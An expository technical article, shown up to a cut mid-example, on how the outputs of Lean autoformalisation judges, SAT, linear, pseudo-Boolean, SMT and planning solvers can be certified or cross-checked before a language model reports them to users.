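The length of a proof makes little difference to the work of confirming what it proves. For the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the reviewers used tools that unfold all the definitions in a theorem and compare the result to a trusted statement, in this case Mathlib's. They did not have to read the lemmas to learn what had been proved.

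Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading pure mathematics journal, by how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean. In ten months they wrote 50 statements by hand, covering 36 of the 40 easiest papers and none of the 74 in the two hardest categories. Mathlib still lacks the basic concepts for many of the hard papers.

Expert readers also miss errors. After reviewing all 50 statements in depth, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra audit them in three rounds. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the formalisations, or 22%. For seven other papers, they revealed that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The prompt asked the models to test special cases of the definitions and to look for easy proofs or disproofs, which amounts to step 1. People then reviewed each finding, which is much easier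 than searching for errors. Nobody has reported another mistake since the release.

Mickus and Petkevičius found a different problem when they audited ten projects on fast integer multiplication. The platform marked five of the projects as proved, but only three of these established the full claim. The other two covered only particular numerical cases. A single auditor made these judgements, and a second might have disagreed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, any two of the three reviewers agreed on only 76% to 91% of statements.

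### How well automatic judges do

Zhang and colleagues accept a Lean statement if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. They tested this rule on 59 statements written by Aristotle, a system for reasoning in Lean. Three reviewers assessed the same statements independently. The rule's result matched the majority view on 54 statements, and the reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 that it accepted.

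Those figures partly reflect how good Aristotle's translations were. Of the 53 statements that compiled, the reviewers judged 47 faithful and 6 unfaithful. The judges accepted two of those six, and the reviewers were split over one of the two. A user needs to know what share of unfaithful statements the judges accept, and six cases are too few to estimate it. The share of acceptances that reviewers confirm can be high even when the judges reject very few unfaithful statements.

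Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, report more cases of this kind. Their system looks for the first wrong step in a written proof by translating individual steps into Lean. Before it relies on a Lean result, a model scores the statement for faithfulness:

S = √(S_premises × S_conclusion) × S_overall

The first two scores measure how well the statement preserves the assumptions and the conclusion of the original step. The third covers problems such as a reversed implication or a vacuous claim. Because the formula multiplies the scores, a zero for any of them makes S zero. Two experts, working blind, judged 135 statements that the model had accepted or rejected.

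| Experts' judgement | Model accepted | Model rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 105 | 10 |
| Unfaithful | 13 | 7 |

Faithful statements made up 89% of those the model accepted and 85% of the whole set, so a judge that accepted everything would have done almost as well on this measure. The model accepted 13 of the 20 unfaithful statements. Six of those 13 were vacuous or trivial, and an emptiness test might have caught some of them.

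The judge still helped. When Wang and colleagues relaxed its thresholds, the share of 350 olympiad proofs for which the system gave exactly the right result fell from 81.4% to 70.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% by reading the proofs without Lean, so formal evidence with a weak check on faithfulness was no better than no formal evidence.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva et al., 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that reports which of a paper's results a Lean project has formalised. For each result, a search program finds up to 20 candidate statements in the code, and a model decides whether any is equivalent to the paper's version or only a partial match. A separate program checks whether the proof is complete. The model does not receive the outcome of that check, so a mistake by the model cannot make LeanTrail report an unproved Lean statement as proved.

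On 98 definitions and results from three projects, LeanTrail gave the correct status for 91.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. About half of the items were missing from the code, which both models recognised easily. The two models made opposite errors on the rest. With Gemini, 17.9% of the items the tool reported as formalised were not. With GPT-6 Sol, the tool never made that mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the formalised items because the model treated harmless differences, such as a rounded threshold, as mismatches. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so the 17.9% and 52.4% figures are rough.

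The mismatches can be subtle. One theorem in the sample requires a single constant that works for every set of numbers, but the Lean version allows a different constant for each set. Asking the same model again would not help much, because repeated runs gave the same status for 96 or 97 of the 98 items. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm a "formalised" status before anyone relies on it.

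A judge can also be less capable than the models it grades. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and it rejected 54 statements that compiled. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, which weakens this result. But the judge also gave different grades to the two statements in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and that evidence does not depend on any model's opinion.

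### What no algorithm can settle

Better models will make fewer of these errors, but none can escape the limit that Bastounis and colleagues proved: no program can always tell whether the object that a text defines exists. The proof works as follows. Take a numbered list of all polynomials in k + 1 variables with whole-number coefficients, and let pₑ be number e on the list. A textbook defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. This number exists exactly when

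∃n ∀x₁ … ∀xₖ: pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) ≠ 0.

A translator that refuses exactly when nₑ does not exist would have to decide this condition for every e.

Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions, and work on it has shown that no such method exists. For any computer program there is a polynomial, with nine unknowns besides n, whose equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. The number nₑ then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Solving the halting problem would not be enough to decide whether nₑ exists, because that settles one input at a time and there are infinitely many. Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder definitions, with no upper limit on difficulty, by adding further layers of "for all" and "there exists".

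The theorem applies to a translator that must always respond with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, not to one that may answer "I don't know". The proof also requires texts that can mention arbitrary polynomial equations, which payroll rules cannot. Five true-or-false variables have only 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so a program can check emptiness and equivalence by trying them all. Both are also decidable for rules that only add and compare whole numbers, such as limits on working hours, but not in general for rules that can multiply unknown whole numbers together.

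A fixed vocabulary also reduces the work in the other steps. The company can specify in a glossary, for example, whether r means that the policy permits access or that the file server grants it. Once experts have reviewed the glossary, a person needs to read only a few clauses for each new question. A simple template can turn (¬r∨f) into "if the person can read payroll files, the person is in Finance", so back-translation no longer needs a language model. The templates could still be wrong, but someone can check them once for all later questions.

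The language model still has to choose the right clauses for each question. The undecidability result does not prevent it from doing so reliably in such a small domain, but nothing guarantees that it will. If neither the officer's question nor the written policy mentions emergency access, every version of the formula will probably leave it out.

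## Certificates a solver can give for its answer

Even when a formula means what the user asked, a bug in the solver can produce the wrong verdict. Proving a fast solver correct in advance is very difficult because its speed comes from intricate, heavily optimised code. Checking a certificate for each answer is much easier. McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer popularised the term "certifying algorithm" for a program that supplies a certificate with each answer.

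*GraphTrials* (2024) formalizes the idea with a test W that takes the input x, the output y and the certificate w. Whenever W(x, y, w) is true, y must be the correct output for x, and there must be a simple proof of this. W must also be quick to evaluate, and the program that evaluates it is the checker.

Suppose a manager wants to split the staff into two shifts so that no two rivals work together. If such a split exists, it is the certificate. If none exists, the solver can return a ring with an odd number of people in which each person is a rival of the next, such as Ann, Ben and Cara, who are all rivals of one another. The shifts would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of people.

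Such checkers have long been used in practice. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes LEDA, a library of algorithms that can run a checker after every call. The checker for one of its more complex algorithms fits on one page. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of finding as many compatible pairs as possible in a network. The certificate is a labelling of the network that gives an upper limit on the number of pairs in any solution, so no solution can have more pairs than one that reaches the limit.

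In the shift example, both answers have short certificates. For satisfiability, a witness for "yes" is never longer than the list of variables, but a refutation, which certifies "no", may be far longer than the formula. Complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind, as Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp note in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016). In practice, a "yes" is therefore quick to confirm, and most of the work on certificates concerns "no".

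### Satisfiability

The payroll formula has the clauses 1 (¬r∨f), 2 (¬f∨t), 3 (¬c∨¬t), 4 (c) and 5 (r). Without clause 4, it is satisfiable, with the witness r = f = t = 1, c = 0. The checker accepts this witness because each remaining clause has a true entry: f in clause 1, t in clause 2, ¬c in clause 3 and r in clause 5.

With clause 4 back in place, the solver has to refute the formula, which it can do with a single rule, resolution. If one clause contains x and another contains ¬x, then whichever value x has, something else in one of the two clauses must be true. The rule therefore joins the two clauses and leaves out x and ¬x.

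| Line | New clause | From lines | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (f) | 5 and 1 | The person is in Finance |
| 7 | (t) | 6 and 2 | The person is vetted |
| 8 | (¬c) | 7 and 3 | The person is not a contractor |
| 9 | empty | 8 and 4 | Contradiction |

The empty clause has no entries that could be true, so no assignment satisfies it. Any assignment that satisfied the five original clauses would also satisfy lines 6 to 9, so no such assignment exists. The checker has to confirm that each step is valid and that lines 1 to 5 are the user's formula. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva (2009), in *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving*, made the second check optional in their checker and believed that most checkers of the time left it out.

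Solvers for large formulas learn millions of clauses. A proof in the DRAT format lists them in the order the solver learned them and records which clauses it later deleted. For the payroll formula, the list is f, t, ¬c and the empty clause. DRAT does not record how the solver derived each clause, so the checker has to work that out. To confirm f, the checker assumes ¬f and looks for clauses that have only one way left to be true. Clause 5 forces r to be true, and clause 1 then cannot be true, so f must be true.

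Searching millions of clauses for every line of a proof is slow. The LRAT format removes the search by adding hints, which are the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. If r, f, t and c are variables 1 to 4, line 6 becomes "6 2 0 5 1 0". Clause 6 consists of variable 2, its hints are clauses 5 and 1, and a zero ends each list. The checker looks only at those two clauses. With hints, the whole refutation can fit on one line, the empty clause with hints 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

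Cruz-Filipe and colleagues measured the effect of hints with GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT. On 280 formulas that a solver had proved unsatisfiable, their checker took 14 minutes with hints, while the standard DRAT checker took more than 30 hours without them. They also published a version of the checker in 25 lines of Python. At the time, a modified DRAT checker still had to do the slow search beforehand to compute the hints, but users no longer had to trust that search. The solver CaDiCaL now writes LRAT directly.

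DRAT and LRAT also permit RAT steps, which can mislead a narrator. A RAT step may add a clause that does not follow from the formula, as long as the addition cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. In the version of the payroll rules with emergency access, e appears only in (¬r∨f∨e), never as ¬e. Setting e to true cannot break a rule, so a solver may add the clause (e). The final verdict remains correct, but a narrator that treated this line as a fact would tell the officer that everyone has emergency access. Intermediate lines are safe to quote as consequences of the rules only if no RAT step comes before them.

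### How large refutations become

The best-known example of a huge refutation concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The question is whether one can colour each number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) proved that this is possible for n up to 7,824 and impossible for any larger n. The witness for 7,824 is a list of colours that an ordinary computer can check immediately. The refutation for 7,825 covers a million cases and takes up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format.

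Solving the problem took about 35,000 hours of processor time and checking the proof about 16,000. The proof still took up 14 terabytes after compression, so the team published 68 gigabytes of files that describe the million cases, from which a solver can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later confirmed the proof with a checker that they had formally verified. But Szeider (2026) reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead by August 2026. A certificate of this size is public in principle, but few people can store it, and it may not stay available.

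Szeider checks each certificate while the solver is still writing it and never stores it. He tested this on the theorem that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solvers produced 174 terabytes of certificates for 312,418 cases, and every certificate passed. Szeider estimates that checking took about 21% as long as solving. Because of a technical flaw in the version of the tool used for this run, the results do not combine into a single Lean theorem, and Szeider does not claim one. A reader who doubts the result has to repeat the solving, since no certificate remains.

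Most certificates are far smaller. In Szeider's comparison, the verified checker lrat_isa took 0.76 seconds on a 276-megabyte certificate. Another verified checker, cake_lpr, took 43 minutes on a 58.7-gigabyte certificate for a formula that had taken almost five hours to solve. Size is still a difficulty, and *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) proposes shortening proofs with reusable lemmas, which a separate program expands into ordinary DRAT for the checker.

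Nearly all leading SAT solvers can produce proofs of unsatisfiability because the annual SAT Competition requires them. *Determinism in the Certification of UNSAT Proofs* (Libal and Steele, 2017) dates this rule to 2013 for the main tracks, and the competition's *Output Format* (2026) still includes it. In 2025, a solver had 5,000 seconds per formula and the checker had 45,000. An "unsatisfiable" answer did not count if the checker ran out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking usually takes about as long as solving, and much less time with the LRAT proof format. Checking failed for some of the biggest proofs on machines with 30 gigabytes of memory.

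Solvers that run on many processors at once are harder to certify. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) reports that its parallel solver performed significantly worse in the 2026 competition when it checked proofs in real time.

Some proofs also contain lines that the checker accepts without verifying. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes an exhaustive search that adds a clause to block each solution it finds, so that the solver looks for a new one. The proof records these clauses as "trusted additions". If one of them also blocked a solution not yet found, the search could miss that solution and the proof would still pass.

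### Linear optimisation

An "optimal" verdict makes two claims: that a solution achieves a certain value and that no solution does better. Suppose a workshop makes x batches of one product and y of another, with profits of 3 and 2 per batch. It wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x + 3y ≤ 9, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

A solver returns the point (3, 1) and the verdict "optimal value 11". The point is a witness that a profit of 11 is achievable. It satisfies every limit, since 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and x = 3, and its profit is 9 + 2 = 11.

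For the second claim the solver supplies one multiplier per limit, here 2, 0 and 1. The checker multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

2(x + y) + 0(x + 3y) + 1(x) ≤ 2·4 + 0·9 + 1·3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every permitted plan obeys the three limits and so obeys their sum, which means no plan earns more than 11. The same method works for any number of limits. If the problem is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, the multipliers λ must be at least zero and satisfy λA ≥ c in every column. Then c·x ≤ λAx ≤ λ·b, so λ·b is an upper bound on c·x. The strong duality theorem guarantees that whenever a linear problem has an optimum, some choice of multipliers gives a bound equal to it. The certificate consists of one multiplier per limit, and checking it takes one pass through the problem.

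The multipliers also help a language model explain the answer. The zero means the second limit does not affect the bound. The 2 means the bound rises by 2 for each unit added to the first limit. If that limit goes from 4 to 5, the bound becomes 13, and the plan (3, 2) reaches it.

When the limits contradict each other, multipliers can prove that too. Suppose a customer insists on x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2, which are the same as −x ≤ −3 and −y ≤ −2. Adding these to x + y ≤ 4, with a multiplier of 1 for each, gives 0 ≤ −1. Multipliers that produce an impossible inequality like this are called a Farkas certificate. By Farkas's lemma, they exist whenever no real numbers satisfy a set of linear limits.

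The arithmetic has to be exact. If a solver rounds the first multiplier to 1.999, the left side becomes 2.999x + 1.999y. Its coefficients are now smaller than those in the profit, 3x + 2y, so the strict check fails. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which presents a widely used open solver, notes that almost all solvers for problems with whole-number variables calculate with rounded numbers and error tolerances. Such solvers cannot produce certificates that hold exactly.

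### Whole-number variables

Suppose the third limit is x ≤ 2.5 and the workshop can make only whole batches. The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 now prove that the profit is at most 10.5. The plan (2.5, 1.5) reaches that value but requires fractional batches. Since 3x + 2y must be a whole number, the checker can round the bound down to 10, which the plan (2, 2) earns.

Rounding the final bound is often not enough, and the solver then splits the problem into cases. Here x is either at most 2 or at least 3. In the first case, the multipliers 2, 0 and 1 give a bound of 8 + 2 = 10. In the second, x ≥ 3 contradicts x ≤ 2.5. The bound of 10 therefore holds in both cases, so it holds without assuming either one. A certificate in the VIPR format is a long list of steps that add limits, round, or combine cases.

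SCIP 10 can write VIPR certificates in its exact mode, and a formally verified checker exists for them. Writing and checking a certificate takes no longer than solving the problem, but exact solving is slow. In tests with a two-hour limit, the exact mode solved 161 of the 350 benchmark cases that at least one setting of SCIP solved, while the ordinary mode solved 342. The exact mode was also about ten times slower.

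The VIPR certificate also covers only the simplified problem that the solver produces before the search, in a stage called presolving. SCIP separately confirms that the final solution satisfies the original problem's constraints, so the user has certified evidence that the plan works and earns what the solver reports. But the evidence that no better plan exists depends on presolving being correct. SCIP can certify that stage only for problems with yes-or-no variables and whole-number data.

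Size is also a problem for VIPR certificates. Earlier researchers had estimated that solving one hard mathematical problem in a single run would produce a certificate of more than a terabyte, too large for the checker. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) split the problem into 38 parts and obtained certificates totaling 14 gigabytes, but no certificate confirms that the parts together cover the whole problem.

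A language model may also rewrite an optimisation problem to make it easier to solve, and a VIPR certificate for the rewritten problem proves nothing about the original. *RPX* (2026) addresses this with a certificate that relates the two versions and includes a way to turn a solution of one into a solution of the other.

### Pseudo-Boolean problems

Pseudo-Boolean problems combine the yes-or-no variables of SAT with the arithmetic of linear optimisation. Each constraint is a weighted sum of variables or their negations, such as 3a + 2b + c̄ ≥ 3, where c̄ = 1 − c. A clause is a simple case, because "at least one of these is true" means that their sum is at least 1. The payroll clauses become

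r̄ + f ≥ 1, f̄ + t ≥ 1, c̄ + t̄ ≥ 1, c ≥ 1 and r ≥ 1.

Adding all five inequalities gives 5 on the right. On the left, each variable appears once with its negation, and each such pair adds up to 1, so the total is 4. This one addition replaces the four resolution steps and gives 4 ≥ 5, a contradiction.

VeriPB is the main proof format for pseudo-Boolean reasoning and also the name of its checker. Following the conventions in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), the single line "pol 1 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 +" adds constraints 1 through 5. VeriPB then expands the proof into more explicit steps for CakePB, a formally verified checker.

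Arithmetic can make proofs much shorter. Ten pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only nine holes. Szeider's LRAT certificate for this fact takes up 63 megabytes. Using counting constraints, a solver can add up ten statements that each pigeon has at least one hole and nine that each hole has at most one pigeon. The total number of placements would then have to be at least 10 and at most 9, which is impossible. A language model could repeat this argument to a user, but could hardly repeat 63 megabytes of clauses.

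VeriPB certifies optimal values as well as contradictions. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) uses it for MaxSAT, where every constraint is a clause and the solver minimises a weighted sum of variables.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) shows how much certificates cover and what resources they require. Each single-processor solver had an hour per problem, proofs could be up to 100 gigabytes, and the checkers had five hours.

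| Solver, on 585 optimisation problems | Solved | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Local-PB (overall winner, no certificates) | 369 | 0 |
| RoundingSat, proof writing off | 321 | 0 |
| RoundingSat, proof writing on | 318 | 317 |
| Exact, proof writing on | 297 | 262 |

RoundingSat solved only three fewer problems when it had to write proofs. The choice of solver made a larger difference, since Local-PB solved 52 more problems than RoundingSat could certify. On the 492 problems without an objective, the best certifying solver answered "unsatisfiable" 249 times, and the checkers confirmed 244 of these answers.

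### SMT

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with specialised procedures for numbers and other data. Suppose contractors have contracts of at most 12 months and payroll access requires a contract of at least 24 months. If m is the contract length in months, the solver treats m ≤ 12 and m ≥ 24 as two true-or-false variables, p and q. Boolean logic allows both to be true, so the arithmetic procedure adds the clause (¬p∨¬q) to rule that out. The certificate has to justify this clause, and a Farkas certificate is enough, since adding m ≤ 12 and −m ≤ −24 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −12.

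Part of an SMT solver's certificate can look like LRAT. But the certificate also has to justify the steps where the solver rewrites formulas before it starts solving, introduces new symbols, and applies general statements to particular cases. It also needs separate rules for each kind of data.

The solver cvc5 can write proofs in several formats, including Alethe, which the checker Carcara reads. lean-smt replays cvc5 proofs in Lean. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that existing SMT checkers either skip some steps or cover only some of the rules, kinds of data or preprocessing.

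Philipp used AI agents to extend z3, another leading SMT solver, so that it writes a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer. Steps that z3 cannot yet justify appear as explicit holes, and the checker rejects any proof that depends on one. All 3,726 queries in the test, which came from verifying 20 programs, passed. Checking them took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the verification. But Philipp designed the format to cover these programs, so the result is not an estimate for SMT problems in general. For example, the extension does not yet certify formulas about text strings.

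A valid SMT proof can also be about the wrong problem. SMT solvers let a user add constraints temporarily and withdraw them later, as the emptiness test for the payroll rules does with the clause (r). Philipp found that Sundance, a new solver that writes proofs, ignores the withdrawal. It answered "unsatisfiable" because of a contradiction in withdrawn constraints and supplied a correct proof for the problem with those constraints still included. The checker must therefore read the problem from the original input, not from the solver's copy.

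### Planning

A planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The plan itself serves as the certificate. The checker simulates the actions in order, confirms that each is allowed in the state where it is applied, and tests whether the last state meets the goal.

Suppose the officer asks whether a contractor could ever obtain payroll access through a series of permitted account changes. Joining Finance requires vetting, vetting is closed to contractors, and only Finance staff can receive payroll access. Contractors may change desks, teams outside Finance, and passwords as often as they like, so there is no limit to the number of sequences to try. A "no" needs a property that no action can change. One such property is "an unvetted contractor outside Finance without payroll access", and the checker confirms three facts about it:

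- The starting state has the property.
- No goal state has it.
- Every permitted action leads from a state with the property to another state with the property.

It follows that no sequence of actions, however long, reaches the goal.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends this method to cost. Its certificate contains proofs of the same three facts, but the third only has to hold for actions that keep the total cost below a limit. If the limit equals the cost of a plan that has passed simulation, that plan has the lowest possible cost. The proofs are in pseudo-Boolean form, and the time to check them grows only polynomially with the size of the task and the certificate.

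### How often solvers are wrong

In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) generated about ten million formulas to find bugs in z3 and cvc5, and 727 of them triggered one. After removing duplicates, they reported 45 bugs, of which the developers confirmed 43 and fixed 40.

| Kind of bug | Number | Effect in a system with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 35 | The user gets no answer |
| Invalid witness | 6 | Substitution exposes the error |
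| Wrong verdict | 4 | Substitution exposes a wrong "yes", but only a refutation check exposes a wrong "no" |

Three of the z3 bugs had been present for more than six years. The formulas were built to expose bugs, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Errors are rare on standard benchmarks. For example, cvc5 has an error score of 0 on 5,682 problems in SMT-COMP's *Competition results for the Equality_NonLinearArith division in the Unsat Core Track* (2025).

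The errors cluster in new features and unusual settings. Eleven of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found involve recently added kinds of data or extensions that only one solver supports. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) tried many combinations of solver options and recorded 6,661 runs with wrong witnesses, most of them linked to a few options. The tuning system tested every witness, so the wrong ones did no damage. A language model that writes formulas from a solver's manual may well use features that few people have tried, so an error rate measured on old benchmarks could be too low for that model's formulas.

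Philipp's tests in November 2026 found several wrong "no" answers. One z3 formula asks for a set B that contains 0, has no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and satisfies |B ∪ B| = 4. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 answered "unsatisfiable" in its default settings in every version that Philipp tried. The solver clasp reported that a problem with two solutions had none, and in another case it returned a wrong optimum. Ordinary clasp users were unlikely to meet these errors, because the program that usually prepares clasp's input avoids the pattern that triggers them. Within three days of Philipp's report, clasp's developers had fixed both reported bugs, and z3's developers had fixed two of three.

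Competitions catch few errors of this kind without certificates. In *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the organisers of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition warn that only "satisfiable" answers are guaranteed to be true. Without a proof, they can test an "unsatisfiable" answer only by checking whether another solver found a solution, and an "optimum" only by checking whether another solver found a better one. Philipp also found bugs in three proof checkers, each of which accepted a "refutation" of a satisfiable formula.

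### What to tell the user when the answer is incomplete

If a solver runs out of time or answers "unknown", the language model can tell the user only that the question is still open and why the solver stopped. A timeout is not even weak evidence for "no", since the payroll solver might have been about to find a contractor with access when its time ran out. The reason for stopping is useful because more time or memory may settle some questions, while others may use features the solver does not support. SAT solvers often do not give the reason. Codel and colleagues describe only three standard results, "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" and "unknown", and suggest separate codes for running out of time and running out of memory.

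More time does not always help, because no program can decide every problem that multiplies unknown whole numbers. cvc5 left 583 of the 5,682 SMT-COMP problems above unsolved, and it timed out on 475 of them.

Optimisation solvers can often give a useful partial answer. Suppose the solver for the original workshop problem stops after finding the plan (2, 2), which earns 10, and the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, which prove that no plan can earn more than 11. The narrator may then say that the best profit is between 10 and 11. It must not call the plan optimal, and it should not say "almost optimal" without giving the two numbers.

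If a planner's limited search has proved only that no plan costs less than 20, the language model's explanation has to include that limit, because "there is no plan" would be a much stronger claim.

Sometimes the solver answers "unsatisfiable" but the checker rejects the certificate or does not finish. The narrator may then say that the solver found no solution and that the check did not confirm this, but it should not say that the answer is wrong. Darbari and colleagues list three possible reasons for a rejection: the formula is satisfiable, the formula is unsatisfiable but the proof has an error, or the proof is in a form that the checker cannot follow.

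### Certificates by type of problem

| Problem and verdict | Certificate | Checker | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, "satisfiable" | Assignment | Substitution into every clause | None for the formula itself |
| SAT, "unsatisfiable" | DRAT or LRAT refutation | cake_lpr, lrat_isa | Very large proofs, parallel solvers, trusted additions |
| Linear, "optimal" | Solution and multipliers | Exact arithmetic | Solvers that round their numbers |
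| Linear, "infeasible" | Farkas multipliers | Exact arithmetic | Solvers that round their numbers |
| Whole-number, "optimal" or "infeasible" | VIPR file | SCIP's checker or a verified one | Most presolving, splitting into parts, slow exact solving |
| Pseudo-Boolean, "optimal" or "unsatisfiable" | VeriPB proof | VeriPB, then CakePB | Some of the strongest solvers write no proofs |
| SMT, "unsatisfiable" | Alethe or another proof with steps for each kind of data | Carcara, lean-smt, Philipp's checkers | Some kinds of data, rules and preprocessing |
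| Planning, "plan found" | The plan | Step-by-step simulation | Does not show that the plan is the cheapest |
| Planning, "no plan" or "cheapest plan" | Property that no permitted action changes, with proofs | Pseudo-Boolean proof checker | A cost limit in the proof also limits the conclusion |

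## Checking an answer that comes without a certificate

Many solvers, including strong ones such as Local-PB, don't produce certificates. A "yes" is still easy to confirm if the solver returns a witness. For a "no", an "optimal" or a bare number, a system can recompute the answer with a different method, check it with random tests, obtain a cryptographic proof that the program ran as written, or ask a language model to review it.

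### Recompute by another route

The original payroll formula has four variables, each true (1) or false (0), so it has 2⁴ = 16 assignments. A program of a few lines can try them all, and each one makes at least one clause false.

| Assignments | Number | False clause |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 8 | (c) |
| c = 1, r = 0 | 4 | (r) |
| c = r = 1, f = 0 | 2 | (¬r∨f) |
| c = r = f = 1, t = 0 | 1 | (¬f∨t) |
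| c = r = f = t = 1 | 1 | (¬c∨¬t) |

The numbers add up to 16, so "unsatisfiable" is correct however the solver reached it. For a problem this small, trying every case is the best choice. It gives the same guarantee as a checked refutation and requires trusting only a very simple program.

The number of assignments doubles with each new variable. A computer that tries a billion assignments per second takes about a second for 30 variables, 18 minutes for 40, 13 days for 50 and 36 years for 60.

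For larger formulas, the usual alternative is to run a second solver and compare the answers. This roughly doubles the computation, and its value depends on whether the two solvers make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on one problem in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only one problem in a million. But if a tenth of the first solver's errors have a cause that also affects the second, both are wrong on about one in 10,000.

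Two solvers can give the same wrong answer if they share a library, a flawed published algorithm, or a program that simplifies the formula beforehand. Two versions of one solver are a particularly poor pair because they can share an old bug, like the z3 error with sets that Philipp found. It is better to pair solvers that use different methods and to give each one the original formula. Agreement is still only evidence that the answer is right, but disagreement proves that at least one solver is wrong.

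A second implementation can find errors that nobody was looking for. *FCP* (2026), which presents a method for verifying language model output, compared compiled monitoring programs with a separate reference implementation on random data and found three defects in the compiler. Afterwards, the programs and the reference agreed on all 1,747,852 cycles.

Running the same program twice is a weaker check. SETI@home sent each piece of work to at least two volunteers' computers and accepted results that matched. This catches a faulty machine or a volunteer who invents results, but not a bug in the program that everyone runs. Philipp's project uses reruns for a similar purpose. Before it accepts an AI agent's work, a separate agent rebuilds the software from a clean state and repeats every test, because the project does not count an agent's evidence about its own work.

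### Use a randomised check

Some answers are much quicker to test than to recompute. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C as the product. Freivalds' test picks a random vector v of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bv) with Cv. If C = AB, the two are always equal.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns 51 instead of 50.

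| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fails |

Half of the possible vectors expose the error, and at least half do so for any wrong product. To see why, let D = AB − C and suppose its entry in row i and column j is not zero. Entry i of Dv includes that number multiplied by vⱼ. Switching only vⱼ between 0 and 1 changes entry i of Dv, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k independent rounds with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. For 20 rounds, the limit is 1/1,048,576.

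A round of Freivalds' test takes at most 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix multiplication. When n is 1,000, 20 rounds take at most 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. The test is therefore a shortcut for checking matrix products, although Lu and colleagues write that matrix products, unlike Sudoku, have none.

The guarantee holds only if the checker chooses the vectors after the program has returned C, since a program with access to them earlier could return a wrong matrix that passes. The arithmetic must also be exact, because rounding can make a correct product fail.

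A randomised check is the right choice when a wrong answer shows up in a large share of the possible tests, but a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" may show up in very few. If a formula with 40 variables has exactly one satisfying assignment, a million random guesses have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, so a long run of failed guesses is almost no evidence that a formula is unsatisfiable.

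### Obtain a proof that the program ran

If the solver runs on somebody else's computer, the user may doubt that it ran at all. Verifiable computing lets that computer, called the prover, show that a given program on a given input produced a given output. The user's computer, called the verifier, confirms this with much less work than running the program again. Many current systems work roughly as follows:

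1. A compiler turns the program into instructions for a simple virtual machine.
2. The prover runs the program and records the state of the machine at every step.
3. The prover's software expresses the machine's rules as equations between polynomials, which hold only if each state follows correctly from the one before.
4. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, after which it cannot change the record unnoticed.
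5. The prover shows that the equations hold at random points, which it could not have known in advance.

Many systems use the sum-check protocol for the last step. It verifies a claim about a sum with a huge number of terms, and the payroll formula can show how. Define

g(r, f, t, c) = r · c · (1 − r(1 − f)) · (1 − f(1 − t)) · (1 − ct).

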